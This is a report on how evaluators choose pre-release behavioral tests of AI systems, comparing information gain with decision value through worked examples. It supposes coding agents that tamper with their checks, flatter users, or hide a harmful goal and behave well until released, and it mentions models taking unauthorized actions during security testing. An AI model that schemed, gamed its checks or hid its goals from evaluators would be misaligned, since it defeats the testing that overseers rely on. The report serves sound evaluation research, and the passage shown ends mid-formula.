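# Expected information gain and decision value in choosing behavioral tests of AI systems

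## The release decision and the two ways to rank tests

Before a company releases an AI system, its staff and sometimes outside evaluators run behavioral tests, in which they give the system a set task or scenario and score what it writes or does. The results help the company decide whether to release the system or hold it back. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says such tests inform some of a developer's most consequential decisions, including whether a model is ready to deploy.

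Evaluators can think of many more tests than they have time to run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, outsiders often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Some companies now give them access earlier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for example, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. But testing time is still limited. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes making companies test every new model before using it internally, and even this would start with a wait of only ten days.

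An evaluator has time for one more test before the release decision and must choose among several candidates. Under one rule, she runs the test she expects to learn the most from about what the system is trying to achieve. Under another, she runs the test she expects to improve the decision the most, and a test has no value if she would decide the same way after every possible result. The two rules sometimes rank the tests the same way. The rest of this report examines when the rankings differ and which tests rank higher under each rule.

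### Goal hypotheses and what a result does to them

Suppose the system is a coding agent, which writes and runs software on a user's behalf. The evaluator lists candidate accounts of what the agent is trying to achieve, each specific enough to predict its behavior in a test. These are her goal hypotheses. She might have three:

- The agent tries to do what the user meant (50%).
- It tries to finish in as few steps as possible (40%).
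- It tries to get the highest score from whatever checks its work, and will tamper with the checks if that helps (10%).

In this example, only the goal of scoring highly by any means is harmful. The percentages are her prior, the probabilities she assigns to the hypotheses before the test.

Developers already reason this way, without assigning numbers. In 2026, Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during security testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Evaluators also look for scheming, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model covertly subverting its developers while pursuing goals they did not intend.

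To learn from a test, the evaluator needs likelihoods, which are the probabilities of each result if a given hypothesis is true. For a test that either flags the system or passes it, the likelihoods follow from the hit rate, which is how often the test flags a system that has the harmful goal, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags one that does not. If the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10% for both harmless goals, the evaluator should expect a flag with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.

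Her posterior is the set of probabilities she holds after the result. To calculate it with Bayes' rule, she multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the result, then divides by the total probability of that result. After a flag, the probability of the harmful goal rises from 10% to 0.08/0.17, or 47%. After a pass, it falls to 0.02/0.83, or 2.4%. Doctors often do the same calculation in odds, as *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) explains. The odds after a test are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Here the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.8/0.1 = 8, so the posterior odds are 8 to 9. Even after a flag from a fairly good test, the agent is slightly more likely than not to be harmless, because harmless goals were so much more probable to begin with.

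All of this assumes that the true goal is on the list. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) notes the same assumption for experiments meant to tell rival models apart. This assumption is strong for AI systems. If the agent has a goal that nobody listed, the posterior probabilities will still add up to 100%, even though every hypothesis on the list is false.

### Expected information gain

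AI safety evaluations are experiments, as Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues, and statisticians have long had a theory of how to choose experiments. The most common version starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The evaluator's prior of 50%, 40% and 10% has an entropy of 1.36 bits.

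The expected information gain of a test is the average fall in this entropy:

expected information gain = H(prior) − E_y[H(posterior after y)]

Here y is the test result and E_y is the average over possible results, each weighted by its probability. The evaluator can calculate the expected gain before she runs the test. For the test above, a pass would lower the entropy from 1.36 to 1.13 bits. A flag would raise it to 1.52 bits, because she would go from being fairly confident that the agent is harmless to having little idea. The weighted average is 1.20 bits, so the expected gain is 0.16 bits. Huan and colleagues stress that a result reduces entropy on average, but a particular result can increase it. The expected gain is never negative.

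The same quantity has another form, the mutual information between the goal hypothesis and the result:

expected information gain = H(result) − H(result | goal)

The evaluator can also compare her uncertainty about the result with the average uncertainty that would remain if she knew the goal. A 17% chance of a flag has an entropy of 0.658 bits, and knowing the goal would reduce this to 0.494 bits, so the difference is again 0.16 bits. This form makes it easier to see that an informative test's result must be hard to predict now but easy to predict for anyone who knows the goal. That rules out a test that every system passes, because she can already predict the result, and a coin toss, because knowing the goal wouldn't help her predict it.

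Of the evaluator's 1.36 bits of uncertainty, only 0.47 concern whether the agent's goal is harmful. The other 0.89 concern which harmless goal it has if it is harmless. She may not care about those. She can instead compute the targeted information gain, which is the expected information gain about only the question on which the decision turns:

targeted information gain = H(harmful or not) − E_y[H(harmful or not, after y)]

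The test in the example doesn't distinguish between the two harmless goals, so its targeted gain equals its full gain of 0.16 bits. In general, the targeted gain can be smaller than the full gain but never larger.

The choice of target can greatly affect which experiment is best. Huan and colleagues show this with an example in which an experimenter places one sensor to study a substance spreading from an unknown source in a square. The best spot for finding the source is markedly different from the best spot for predicting the later concentration at a chosen location.

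### The release threshold

None of these formulas contains the consequences of getting the decision wrong. To bring them in, let p be the probability that the system has a harmful goal. Let R be the cost of a wrong release, meaning how much worse it is to release a harmful system than to hold it. Let W be the cost of a wrong hold, meaning how much worse it is to hold a harmless system than to release it. Releasing then has an expected cost of pR, and holding has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Holding is better when pR > (1 − p)W. Rearranging gives the release threshold:

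p* = W / (R + W) = 1 / (1 + r), where r = R/W

The evaluator should hold the system back above the threshold p* and release it below. The threshold is 20% if a wrong release is four times as bad as a wrong hold, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The formula comes from medicine, where the physicians Pauker and Kassirer used it in 1975 to decide when to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. Treating the patient corresponds to holding back the release. It is hard to judge how bad each mistake would be, as the formula requires. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to determine the threshold for that disease, despite several attempts. Nixon and colleagues therefore suggest starting from the probability, p, and computing the ratio of harms at which the two choices are equally good, (1 − p)/p. At a 10% chance of a harmful goal,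 the ratio is nine. A company that cannot put a number on the harm of a wrong release may still be able to say whether it would be more than nine times as bad as a wrong hold.

### Decision value

The decision value of a test, also called the value of information, is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing the result, minus the expected payoff of choosing now:

decision value = E_y[max_a E(u | y)] − max_a E(u)

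Here a is the action, release or hold, and u is the payoff. The two terms apply "max" and "E" in different orders. In the first, the evaluator picks the best action after seeing the result, while in the second she has to pick one action for all cases.

Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of the field, recalls in *Decision Analysis* (2002) that he taught this to business students as a tree with four moves. The decision-maker chooses an experiment, sees the outcome, chooses an act, and then learns the truth. In a release decision, the evaluator chooses a test, sees the result, releases or holds the system, and may later learn what goal the system was pursuing. She solves the tree backward, working out the best act for each result before she compares tests.

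Suppose holding a harmless system carries a loss of 1 unit and releasing a harmful one a loss of 4, so the evaluator would hold when the probability that the system is harmful exceeds 20%. If that probability is 10% before testing, she would release without the test, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.40. With the test, she would hold after a flag, which raises the probability to 47%, and release after a pass, which lowers it to 2.4%. She would then hold a harmless system with probability 0.09 and release a harmful one with probability 0.02, for an expected loss of 0.09 × 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 0.17. The test's decision value is the reduction in expected loss, 0.40 − 0.17 = 0.23 units.

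A test that revealed the goal for certain would have a decision value of 0.40, called the value of perfect information, and no test here could be worth more. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives a public health example. An authority will adopt a policy against traffic pollution only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. The best estimate is 375, with a plausible range from about 120 to 800, so the authority currently wouldn't adopt it. Learning that the true number is 450 would gain nothing, since the decision would stay the same, but learning that it is 700 would gain 200 strokes' worth of benefit. The value of perfect information is the average of such gains over all possible true numbers.

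Decision value is in the same units as the payoffs, so the evaluator can subtract the cost of the test from it to see whether the test is worth running. She can't do this with expected information gain, which is measured in bits. The closest parallel to a release decision may be in chemical safety, where *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* applies decision value to toxicity tests and accounts for both their cost and how long they take.

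A free test never has negative decision value, because the evaluator can always ignore the result, but its value can easily be zero. Suppose the test and the prior stay the same, but a wrong release is now 99 times as bad as a wrong hold. The threshold is then 1%, so the evaluator would hold the system back without the test. She would also hold it back after either result, because a flag raises the probability of a harmful goal and a pass lowers it only to 2.4%, which is still above 1%. The decision value therefore falls from 0.23 to zero. The expected information gain is still 0.16 bits, because it doesn't depend on how bad each error is.

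The prior can have the same effect. As *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains, Pauker and Kassirer split the single threshold into two when a further test is available. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. The test's accuracy determines both thresholds. With the cost ratio back at four to one, the flag-or-pass test can change the release decision only if the prior probability of a harmful goal is between about 3% and 53%.

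### Where the two rules come from

In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments by their expected information gain, a measure he took from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Huan and colleagues write that his reasons did not come from decision theory, although José Bernardo later showed that information can itself count as a payoff. For decades, the calculations required too much computing power for most real problems, but faster computers have changed that.

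The idea of decision value developed at Harvard Business School, where Raiffa joined Robert Schlaifer after teaching standard statistics at Columbia. Raiffa had come to think that much of standard statistics was "not so much wrong but largely irrelevant" to decisions. He and Schlaifer published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961. In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard of Stanford objected that Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities. He pointed out that if losing all your money in the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either one carries the same amount of information by that measure.

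Both rules now come under the name "Bayesian experimental design". In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) say that the framework covers any payoff that depends on the posterior, but they then use the name for expected information gain alone. They call it the most common choice and say it typically performs best. An evaluator who asks for a Bayesian choice of test will therefore probably get the test with the highest expected information gain, possibly without anyone having asked her how bad a wrong release would be.

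## A worked release decision with four tests

A small example shows how much the harm from a wrong release can matter. The system, tests, probabilities and payoffs are all invented. Real hit rates would have to come from experiments on models whose goals are already known.

### The goals and the payoffs

The system is again a coding agent, but the evaluator has a new list of goal hypotheses. They follow three types of AI system that Ajeya Cotra described in a guest post on the blog *Cold Takes*. She compares an AI developer to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with only interviews and work trials to go on. "Saints" want to help the child, "sycophants" want to please the child in the short term, and "schemers" have plans of their own and behave well until they get the job. The evaluator's version is:

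- The agent has the intended goal and tries to do what the user meant (47.5%).
- It seeks approval and tells users what they want to hear (47.5%).
- It has a harmful hidden goal, which it will pursue after release (5%).

Cotra argues that a powerful sycophant could be dangerous too, but in this example the agent's flattery is only a nuisance, and the developer would rather release a flattering agent than hold it back.

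Watching the agent do its ordinary work may not show which goal it has. The post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes this point about training, where several motivations can produce the same behavior but lead to very different behavior in deployment.

Releasing the agent pays +10 units if it has the intended goal or seeks approval, and −100 if it has the harmful goal. Holding it back pays 0 in every case. If p is the probability of the harmful goal, the expected payoff of releasing is

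10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

This is positive when p is below 1/11, so the release threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. In odds, the threshold is 1 to 10, which is the ratio of the two losses.

The probability of the harmful goal is 5%, which is below the threshold, so without a test the evaluator would release the agent. Releasing it has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 units. If she could learn the goal for certain, she would release the agent in the 95% of cases where it is harmless and hold it otherwise, for an expected value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 units. Perfect information is therefore worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 units.

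Her prior has an entropy of 1.236 bits. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) explains Shannon's requirement that entropy can be calculated in stages. Here the first stage is whether the agent's goal is harmful, which accounts for 0.286 bits. The second is which of the two harmless goals it has, if its goal is harmless. That is an even split, so it carries 1 bit, but it arises only 95% of the time, so it contributes 0.95 bits. More than three quarters of her uncertainty is therefore about a difference that doesn't affect whether she should release the agent.

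### The four tests

She has time for one of four tests:

- In the flattery test, the agent reviews a user's bad plan. The test flags the agent if it praises the plan.
- In the trap scenario, the agent gets an apparent chance to do something forbidden without being caught. It seldom takes the chance unless it has the harmful goal, but an agent with that goal is sometimes too cautious to take it.
- In the broad screen, a reviewer reads many records of the agent's work and flags anything suspicious. This catches almost every harmful agent and also a fair number of harmless ones.
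- In the weak probe, the evaluator asks the agent about its plans and flags evasive answers.

The flag rates are:

| Test | Intended goal | Approval seeking | Harmful goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery test | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Trap scenario | 1% | 1% | 60% |
| Broad screen | 15% | 15% | 95% |
| Weak probe | 20% | 20% | 30% |

For example, the broad screen flags the agent with probability 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.19, so the entropy of its result is 0.7015 bits. If the evaluator knew the goal, her average remaining uncertainty about the result would be 0.5937 bits. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.108 bits.

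The screen's decision value comes only from flags, because after a pass she would release the agent, as she would have done without the screen. A flag raises the probability of the harmful goal to 0.0475/0.19 = 25%, so she would hold the agent. There is a 4.75% chance that the agent is harmful and the screen flags it, in which case holding it avoids a loss of 100, for an average gain of 4.75 units. There is a 14.25% chance that the agent is harmless and the screen flags it, in which case holding it gives up 10, for an average loss of 1.425 units. The screen's decision value is therefore 4.75 − 1.425 = 3.325 units.

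The general formula, for a case where she would release without the test and hold after a flag, is

decision value = p × (hit rate) × 100 − (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate) × 10

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) derives this formula for medical tests and traces it to Charles Peirce, who used it in 1884 to calculate the average profit from predicting tornadoes.

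The same steps give the results for all four tests:

| Test | Expected information gain | Chance of harmful goal after a flag | Chance of harmful goal after a pass | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery test | 0.950 bits | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| Trap scenario | 0.115 bits | 75.9% | 2.1% | 2.91 |
| Broad screen | 0.108 bits | 25.0% | 0.3% | 3.33 |
| Weak probe | 0.002 bits | 7.3% | 4.4% | 0 |

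The flattery test has the highest expected information gain, more than eight times that of any other test, so an evaluator choosing by that measure would run it. But it has no decision value, and neither does the weak probe. The broad screen has the highest decision value, so she would run that if she chose by decision value instead. The two measures also rank the trap scenario and the broad screen in opposite orders, although the expected information gain of these two tests is nearly the same.

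### Distinctions that do not matter to the choice

The flattery test almost settles whether the agent seeks approval. If the test flags the agent, approval seeking has a probability of 95% and the intended goal is ruled out. If the agent passes, the intended goal has a probability of 95% and approval seeking is ruled out. Either result reduces the evaluator's entropy from 1.236 to 0.286 bits.

But the chance of the harmful goal stays at 5%. The test flags half of all harmless agents, because half of them seek approval, and it also flags half of the harmful ones, so a flag is no evidence of harm. Since releasing the agent has the same value under both harmless goals, she would release it after either result.

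The test would be worth nothing even if the two 50% rates did not match, as long as it flagged harmful agents at a rate from 5% to 95%. One of its results would raise the chance of the harmful goal above 9.1% only if that rate were outside this range.

Targeted information gain solves this problem by counting only information about whether the goal is harmful. The flattery test then scores 0 bits. The other three tests keep their full scores because they flag both kinds of harmless agent equally often. The new order is the trap scenario, the broad screen, the weak probe and the flattery test. The evaluator would no longer choose a worthless test, but she would still choose the trap scenario over the more valuable broad screen.

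### Results too weak to cross the threshold

The weak probe gives some evidence about whether the goal is harmful, since a flag is 1.5 times as likely from a harmful agent as from a harmless one. A flag raises the probability of a harmful goal from 5% to 7.3%, but the evaluator would still release the agent. The prior odds of a harmful goal are 1 to 19 and the threshold odds are 1 to 10, so a flag would have to be at least 1.9 times as likely from a harmful agent to change the decision.

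*DECIDE-Lab* (Allenbrand, 2026) uses blood tests to show that a more discriminating test can change a decision over a wider range of starting probabilities. In one example, a doctor should treat a patient for bacterial sepsis if the probability of sepsis is at least 35.5%. A procalcitonin test can change the decision if the starting probability is between about 13% and 65%, while a less discriminating lactate test can change it only between about 23% and 45%.

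The release example has similar ranges. The broad screen can change the decision if the prior probability of the harmful goal is between 1.6% and 63%, while the weak probe can do so only between 6.3% and 10.3%. The evaluator's prior of 5% is just below the probe's range.

Targeting the information doesn't help here. The probe's 0.002 bits are already all about whether the goal is harmful, and they still make it look better than nothing. The amount is tiny, so this may seem a harmless mistake, but a worthless test can also bring much more targeted information than a useful one. Take two more invented tests:

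- An oversensitive alarm flags every harmful agent and 55% of harmless ones. It gains 0.042 bits. A flag raises the probability of the harmful goal only to 8.7%, so the evaluator still releases. A pass proves that the agent is harmless, but she was going to release it anyway. The alarm is worth 0.
- A rare catch flags only 2% of harmful agents and no harmless ones. It gains 0.004 bits, about a tenth as much. But a flag proves that the agent is harmful, so she holds it and avoids the loss of 100. The rare catch is worth 0.05 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.1 units.

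Most of the alarm's information comes from results that confirm her existing plan. The rare catch almost never gives her any information, but when it does, she changes the plan.

### Unequal costs of the two errors

The trap scenario and the broad screen can both change the decision, and both give information only about whether the goal is harmful. They differ in how likely each error is. After the trap scenario, the evaluator would release a harmful agent with probability 2% and hold a harmless one with probability 0.95%. After the broad screen, these probabilities are 0.25% and 14.25%.

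The trap scenario leads to far fewer errors than the broad screen, 2.95% against 14.5%, but a wrong release carries ten times the loss of a wrong hold. Compared with perfect information, the trap scenario loses 2 units through wrong releases and 0.095 through wrong holds, a total of 2.095. The broad screen loses 0.25 and 1.425, a total of 1.675. The screen therefore loses less, even though most of its flags are false alarms.

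Expected information gain can't register this difference, whether targeted or not, because its formula contains only probabilities.

Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that there is no limit to how badly this can distort a ranking, even if the information is about the best decision itself. In the proof, a decision-maker must guess two unrelated facts and can look up one of them first. The first fact is as uncertain as a coin flip, and guessing it wrong causes a very small loss. The second is probably false, and guessing it wrong causes a large loss. Suppose the second fact has a 10% chance of being true and the loss from guessing it wrong is 100 times as large. Looking up the first fact gains 1 bit and looking up the second gains 0.47 bits, but looking up the first is worth only a twentieth as much. This fraction shrinks further as the loss from guessing the first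 fact wrong gets smaller. Tuisov also proves that a lookup that gains very little information can't be worth much if the possible loss is bounded.

In the release example, the distortion is much milder. An evaluator who used targeted information gain would pick the trap scenario and get 2.91 units instead of the 3.33 from the broad screen. If the broad screen cost over 0.42 units more to run than the trap scenario, she would be right to pick the trap scenario, but she couldn't tell this from the number of bits.

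The better choice of test also depends on the prior. Böttcher and Felder give a formula for the probability of disease at which one test becomes better than another. For these two tests, the formula gives 3.8%. If the evaluator thought the harmful goal was less likely than that, the losses from the screen's false alarms would outweigh the benefit of its extra detections, and the trap scenario would be the better choice.

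### Changing the loss from a wrong release

Suppose the tests and the prior stay the same, and only the loss from a wrong release changes. The expected information gains stay exactly as they were, but the decision values change a lot:

| Loss from a wrong release | Release threshold | Best choice without a test | Trap scenario | Broad screen | Weak probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33.3% | Release | 0.505 | 0 | 0 |
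| 100 | 9.1% | Release | 2.905 | 3.325 | 0 |
| 150 | 6.3% | Release | 4.405 | 5.700 | 0.350 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | Hold | 0 | 5.575 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flattery test isn't in the table because its value would be 0 in every row. The chance of the harmful goal stays at 5% whatever the test's result, so the test can't change the choice between releasing and holding at any threshold.

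At a loss of 20, the evaluator would hold the agent only if the chance of the harmful goal were above one in three. A flag from the broad screen raises that chance only to 25%, so she would release the agent anyway. A flag from the trap scenario raises it to 76%, so she would hold it. The trap scenario is therefore worth 0.03 × 20 − 0.0095 × 10 = 0.505 units, and the screen is worth nothing. The two tests are worth the same at a loss of 76, and the screen is worth more above that. Information gain therefore ranks the two tests correctly if a wrong release is up to 7.6 times as bad as a wrong hold, and incorrectly for most of the range above that.

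The weak probe also has some value if the loss is between about 127 and 217. At a loss of 150, the threshold is 6.3%, so a flag, which raises the probability to 7.3%, now makes her hold.

Once the loss exceeds 190, she would hold the agent if she had no test. A test can then help only if a pass reassures her enough to release it. A pass from the trap scenario leaves a 2.1% chance of the harmful goal, because the trap misses 40% of harmful agents. At a loss of 1,000, that chance is too high for her to release the agent. A pass from the broad screen leaves only a 0.3% chance, so the screen is still worth 5.575 units. As the loss grows, the reliability of a test's pass comes to matter more than the reliability of its flag.

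At a loss of 10,000, even a pass from the screen doesn't justify release, because it leaves a 0.3% probability that the agent is harmful, above the threshold of 0.1%. The evaluator would hold the agent whatever any one of these tests showed, so each is worth 0. Perfect information would still be worth 9.5 units, the same as at a loss of 1,000, because it would let her release the agent in the 95% of cases where it is harmless.

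Doctors face the same situation when a disease is likely enough to treat without a test. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes this for some patients in Uganda who have HIV and may have tuberculosis. Allenbrand likewise finds that a heavier penalty for missing sepsis can favor immediate treatment over more testing.

The values are largest in the middle of the range. The screen's value peaks at 7.6 units when the loss is 190. At that loss, the threshold equals the prior, so the evaluator is indifferent between releasing and holding. Böttcher and Felder find the same pattern when they vary the probability of disease instead of the losses.

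### Tests that are worth more, or less, together

If the loss from a wrong release is again 100, one run of the weak probe has no decision value. But suppose the evaluator has time for two runs, and that the runs are independent for any given goal, meaning the result of one doesn't change the chance of a flag in the other.

Two flags are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as likely from a harmful agent as from a harmless one. This is above the 1.9 she needs, and the probability of the harmful goal rises to 10.6%. She would therefore hold the agent after two flags and release it otherwise. A harmful agent gets two flags 9% of the time and a harmless one 4% of the time, so the pair is worth

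0.05 × 0.09 × 100 − 0.95 × 0.04 × 10 = 0.45 − 0.38 = 0.07 units

More runs add value slowly. With ten independent runs, she would hold the agent after four or more flags, and the whole set would be worth about 0.60 units, still far less than one run of the trap scenario.

An evaluator who values tests one at a time would skip the first run, because its decision value is 0 by itself, and would never reach the second. Expected information gain has an advantage here because it is slightly above 0 for the first run.

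That advantage is not guaranteed. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes two random bits, where what matters is whether they differ. You can tell only by looking at both, and seeing just one gives you no information about the answer. Each bit on its own therefore has a decision value and an expected information gain of 0, so neither rule would lead anyone to look at the first bit.

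Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *All Substitution Is Local* that if no result from one source of information could change the decision by itself, consulting that source never lowers the value of another and may raise it. In their example, with three possible states and three actions, a source that has no value alone raises the value of a second source from 0.068 to 0.085. This happens mainly because the first source makes one state unlikely, leaving a choice between the two states that the second source is good at telling apart.

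Tests can reduce each other's value only if at least one result of the first would change the decision. The trap scenario is worth 2.905 units alone but adds only 0.069 after the broad screen. If the screen has flagged the agent, the evaluator will hold it even if it then passes the trap scenario. If the agent has passed the screen, the harmful goal is already so unlikely that the trap scenario rarely finds anything. Similarly, in Allenbrand's sepsis example, the lactate test is worth about 4.7 units by itself before costs, but nothing after the procalcitonin test, because it can no longer change the treatment.

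Combining tests can also add value when the stakes are very high. At a loss of 10,000, one run of the broad screen is worth 0, but two independent runs are worth 5.61 units together. If the agent passes both, the chance that it has the harmful goal falls to about 0.02%, below the 0.1% threshold, so the evaluator can release it.

Such a result depends heavily on the runs being independent. If the second run missed exactly the harmful agents that the first had missed, she would still hold the agent after two passes, and the pair of runs would be worth nothing. An agent that can hide its goal in one run of a test might well be able to hide it in the next. Allenbrand similarly warns that if blood test results are correlated among patients with the same disease state, treating them as independent may overstate the value of the second test.

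### Adding a third action

So far, the evaluator could only release the agent or hold it. Suppose the developer can also correct the flattery and then release the agent, again with a loss of 100 for a wrong release:

| Action | Intended goal | Approval seeking | Harmful goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 10 | −100 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct the flattery, then release | 9 | 13 | −100 |

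The correction wastes 1 unit of effort if the agent has the intended goal, adds 3 units if the agent seeks approval, and has no effect if the agent has a harmful goal. Without a test, the best choice is now to correct the agent and then release it, which is worth 0.475 × 9 + 0.475 × 13 − 0.05 × 100 = 5.45 units.

The flattery test can now change what the evaluator does. If the test flags the agent, she would correct it and then release it. If the agent passes, she would release it as it is and save the unit of effort that an unnecessary correction would waste. Since the agent has the intended goal with probability 0.475, the test is worth 0.475 × 1 = 0.475 units. The test is unchanged and still provides 0.95 bits of information, so it has gained value only because the developer can now correct flattery.

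This is a problem for targeted information gain, because someone must decide in advance which question matters. If the question is still whether the goal is harmful, the flattery test scores 0, even though it is now worth something. If the question is instead which of the three goals the agent has, the flattery test ranks first again with 0.95 bits, even though the broad screen is worth nearly seven times as much.

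The new action also slightly lowers the value of the other useful tests, from 2.91 to 2.90 units for the trap scenario and from 3.33 to 3.18 for the broad screen. After either test, the evaluator sometimes holds a harmless agent, and this mistake now loses 11 units on average instead of 10, because she could have corrected the agent and released it.

Adding an option therefore doesn't always make information more valuable. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that a change to a decision leaves every possible test worth at least as much as before if and only if the new problem is equivalent to facing the old decision plus a separate one, with the two payoffs added together. Correcting the flattery fails this condition because it is available only with a release. If the developer could also correct an agent it was holding back, with the same loss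 of 1 or gain of 3, correction would be a separate decision. The trap scenario and the broad screen would then return to their old values, and the flattery test would still be worth 0.475.

In *Making Information More Valuable*, Whitmeyer (2022) studies how having one extra action changes the value of information. In his example, a doctor treating an injured hand can put it in a cast or do nothing. Adding surgery, which is best only if she is confident of a displaced fracture, never makes information less valuable, but adding a cautious middle option, such as stretching exercises, can. If a sprain and a break are equally likely, the exercises may be the best choice both before and after a test that shifts her beliefs only a little, which makes the test worthless.

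A developer's cautious middle option might be a small trial with a few users. Suppose the trial is worth 6 units if the agent is harmless and −20 if it is harmful, and that it replaces the option of correcting the flattery. The trial is then the best choice if the chance of the harmful goal is between 4.8% and 23%. At the original prior of 5%, adding the trial option raises the weak probe's value from 0 to 0.24 units, because a pass lowers the probability to 4.4%, which justifies a full release, while a flag leads to the trial. At a prior of 10%, adding the trial option lowers the probe's value from 0.2 units to 0. Without that option, a pass would change the decision from a hold to a release, but with it, the evaluator would run the trial after either result.

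## Theorems on when the two criteria agree

The results of the worked example depend on invented numbers. Several theorems show how far those results hold for other tests, priors and payoffs.

### Tests that are noisier versions of other tests

Suppose the evaluator has run the broad screen. She can simulate the weak probe's result with a random number generator, reporting a flag with probability 30.6% if the screen flagged the agent and 18.1% if the agent passed. Her simulated results would then flag 30% of harmful agents and 20% of harmless ones, the same rates as the weak probe. She can therefore do anything with the screen that she could do with the probe, so if the two cost the same, she never has a reason to prefer the probe.

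Statisticians call the probe a garbling of the screen. In general, test B is a garbling of test A if someone who doesn't know the goal could use A's result and some random numbers to produce results with B's probabilities under every goal. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that two conditions are equivalent, as Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, explain:

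- B is a garbling of A.
- A's decision value is at least as high as B's for every prior and every set of payoffs.

The first condition implies the second, by the random-number argument. The converse is much harder to prove. A garbling also never has a higher expected information gain than the original test, so the two criteria can't rank a test and its garbling in opposite orders. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, requires that no measure of information rate a garbling above the original test.

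A quick check applies when tests only flag or pass an agent and the question is whether its goal is harmful. Test A is at least as good as test B if A's two results move the probability of harm at least as far in both directions. From a prior of 5%, a pass or a flag moves the probability to 4.4% or 7.3% with the weak probe, 2.1% or 75.9% with the trap scenario, and 0.3% or 25% with the broad screen. The probe's range lies inside both of the others, so it is a garbling of both tests. But a flag from the trap scenario raises the probability more than a flag from the screen, and a pass from the screen lowers it more, so neither is a garbling of the other, and this is the pair on which the two criteria disagreed.

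Ginebra notes that often neither of two experiments is a garbling of the other. For any such pair, the test with the higher information gain is less valuable under some set of payoffs. Otherwise it would be at least as valuable under every set of payoffs, and by Blackwell's theorem the other test would be a garbling of it. Rauh and colleagues add that this holds even for a fixed prior, as long as the prior gives every goal a nonzero probability. An evaluator who knows nothing about the payoffs can therefore discard any test that is a garbling of another, provided it is no cheaper, but she can't rank the remaining tests in an order that holds for every decision.

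A test can give more information than another under every possible prior and still lead to worse decisions. *Orders between channels and implications for partial information decomposition* (2023) calls the more informative test "more capable" and notes that it does not guarantee better decisions. Consider an invented example with two tests of whether a system's goal is harmful. In 70% of runs, the first test settles the question, and in the rest it is inconclusive. The second always gives an answer, which is right 90% of the time. At an even prior, the first test gains 0.70 bits and the second gains 0.53, and the first also gains more at every other prior. But if the prior is even and both errors are equally bad, the evaluator makes fewer errors with the second test. She errs 10% of the time with it, compared with 15% for the first test, which leaves her guessing in 30% of runs.

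With different numbers, one experiment in such a pair can be a garbling of the other. The statistician DeGroot gives an example in *Changes in Utility as Information*. One experiment settles a yes-or-no question a third of the time and otherwise reveals nothing, while another gives the right answer two thirds of the time. Someone with the first experiment could toss a coin whenever it was inconclusive and would also be right two thirds of the time. The second is therefore a garbling of the first, although it always shifts beliefs and the first usually doesn't.

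Targeting the information doesn't remove the problem either. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, a decision-maker chooses between two actions, and there are three possible states:

| State | Probability | Action A pays | Action B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |

To choose well, she only needs to know whether the state is 2. She can consult one of two signals, and both have a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of one third for that question. Their targeted information gain is therefore the same, 0.31 bits, but one signal is worth 1/8 and the other is worth nothing. The worthless signal gives false alarms only in state 1, where switching to action B loses a payoff of 1. The valuable one gives half of its false alarms in state 3, where switching loses nothing. The worthless signal also has the higher full information gain (0.66 bits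 against 0.31). Two tests used in a release decision could likewise differ in value despite equal false-alarm rates, if one gave most of its false alarms on the harmless agents that were most valuable to release.

### A measure of uncertainty for each decision

In 1962, DeGroot showed that decision value and expected information gain have the same form. Each is the average fall in a measure of uncertainty, and every decision has its own measure. To find it, take the expected loss of each available action under the current probabilities and keep the lowest. If p is the probability of a harmful goal, R the cost of a wrong release and W the cost of a wrong hold, the measure for the release decision is

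U(p) = min(pR, (1 − p)W)

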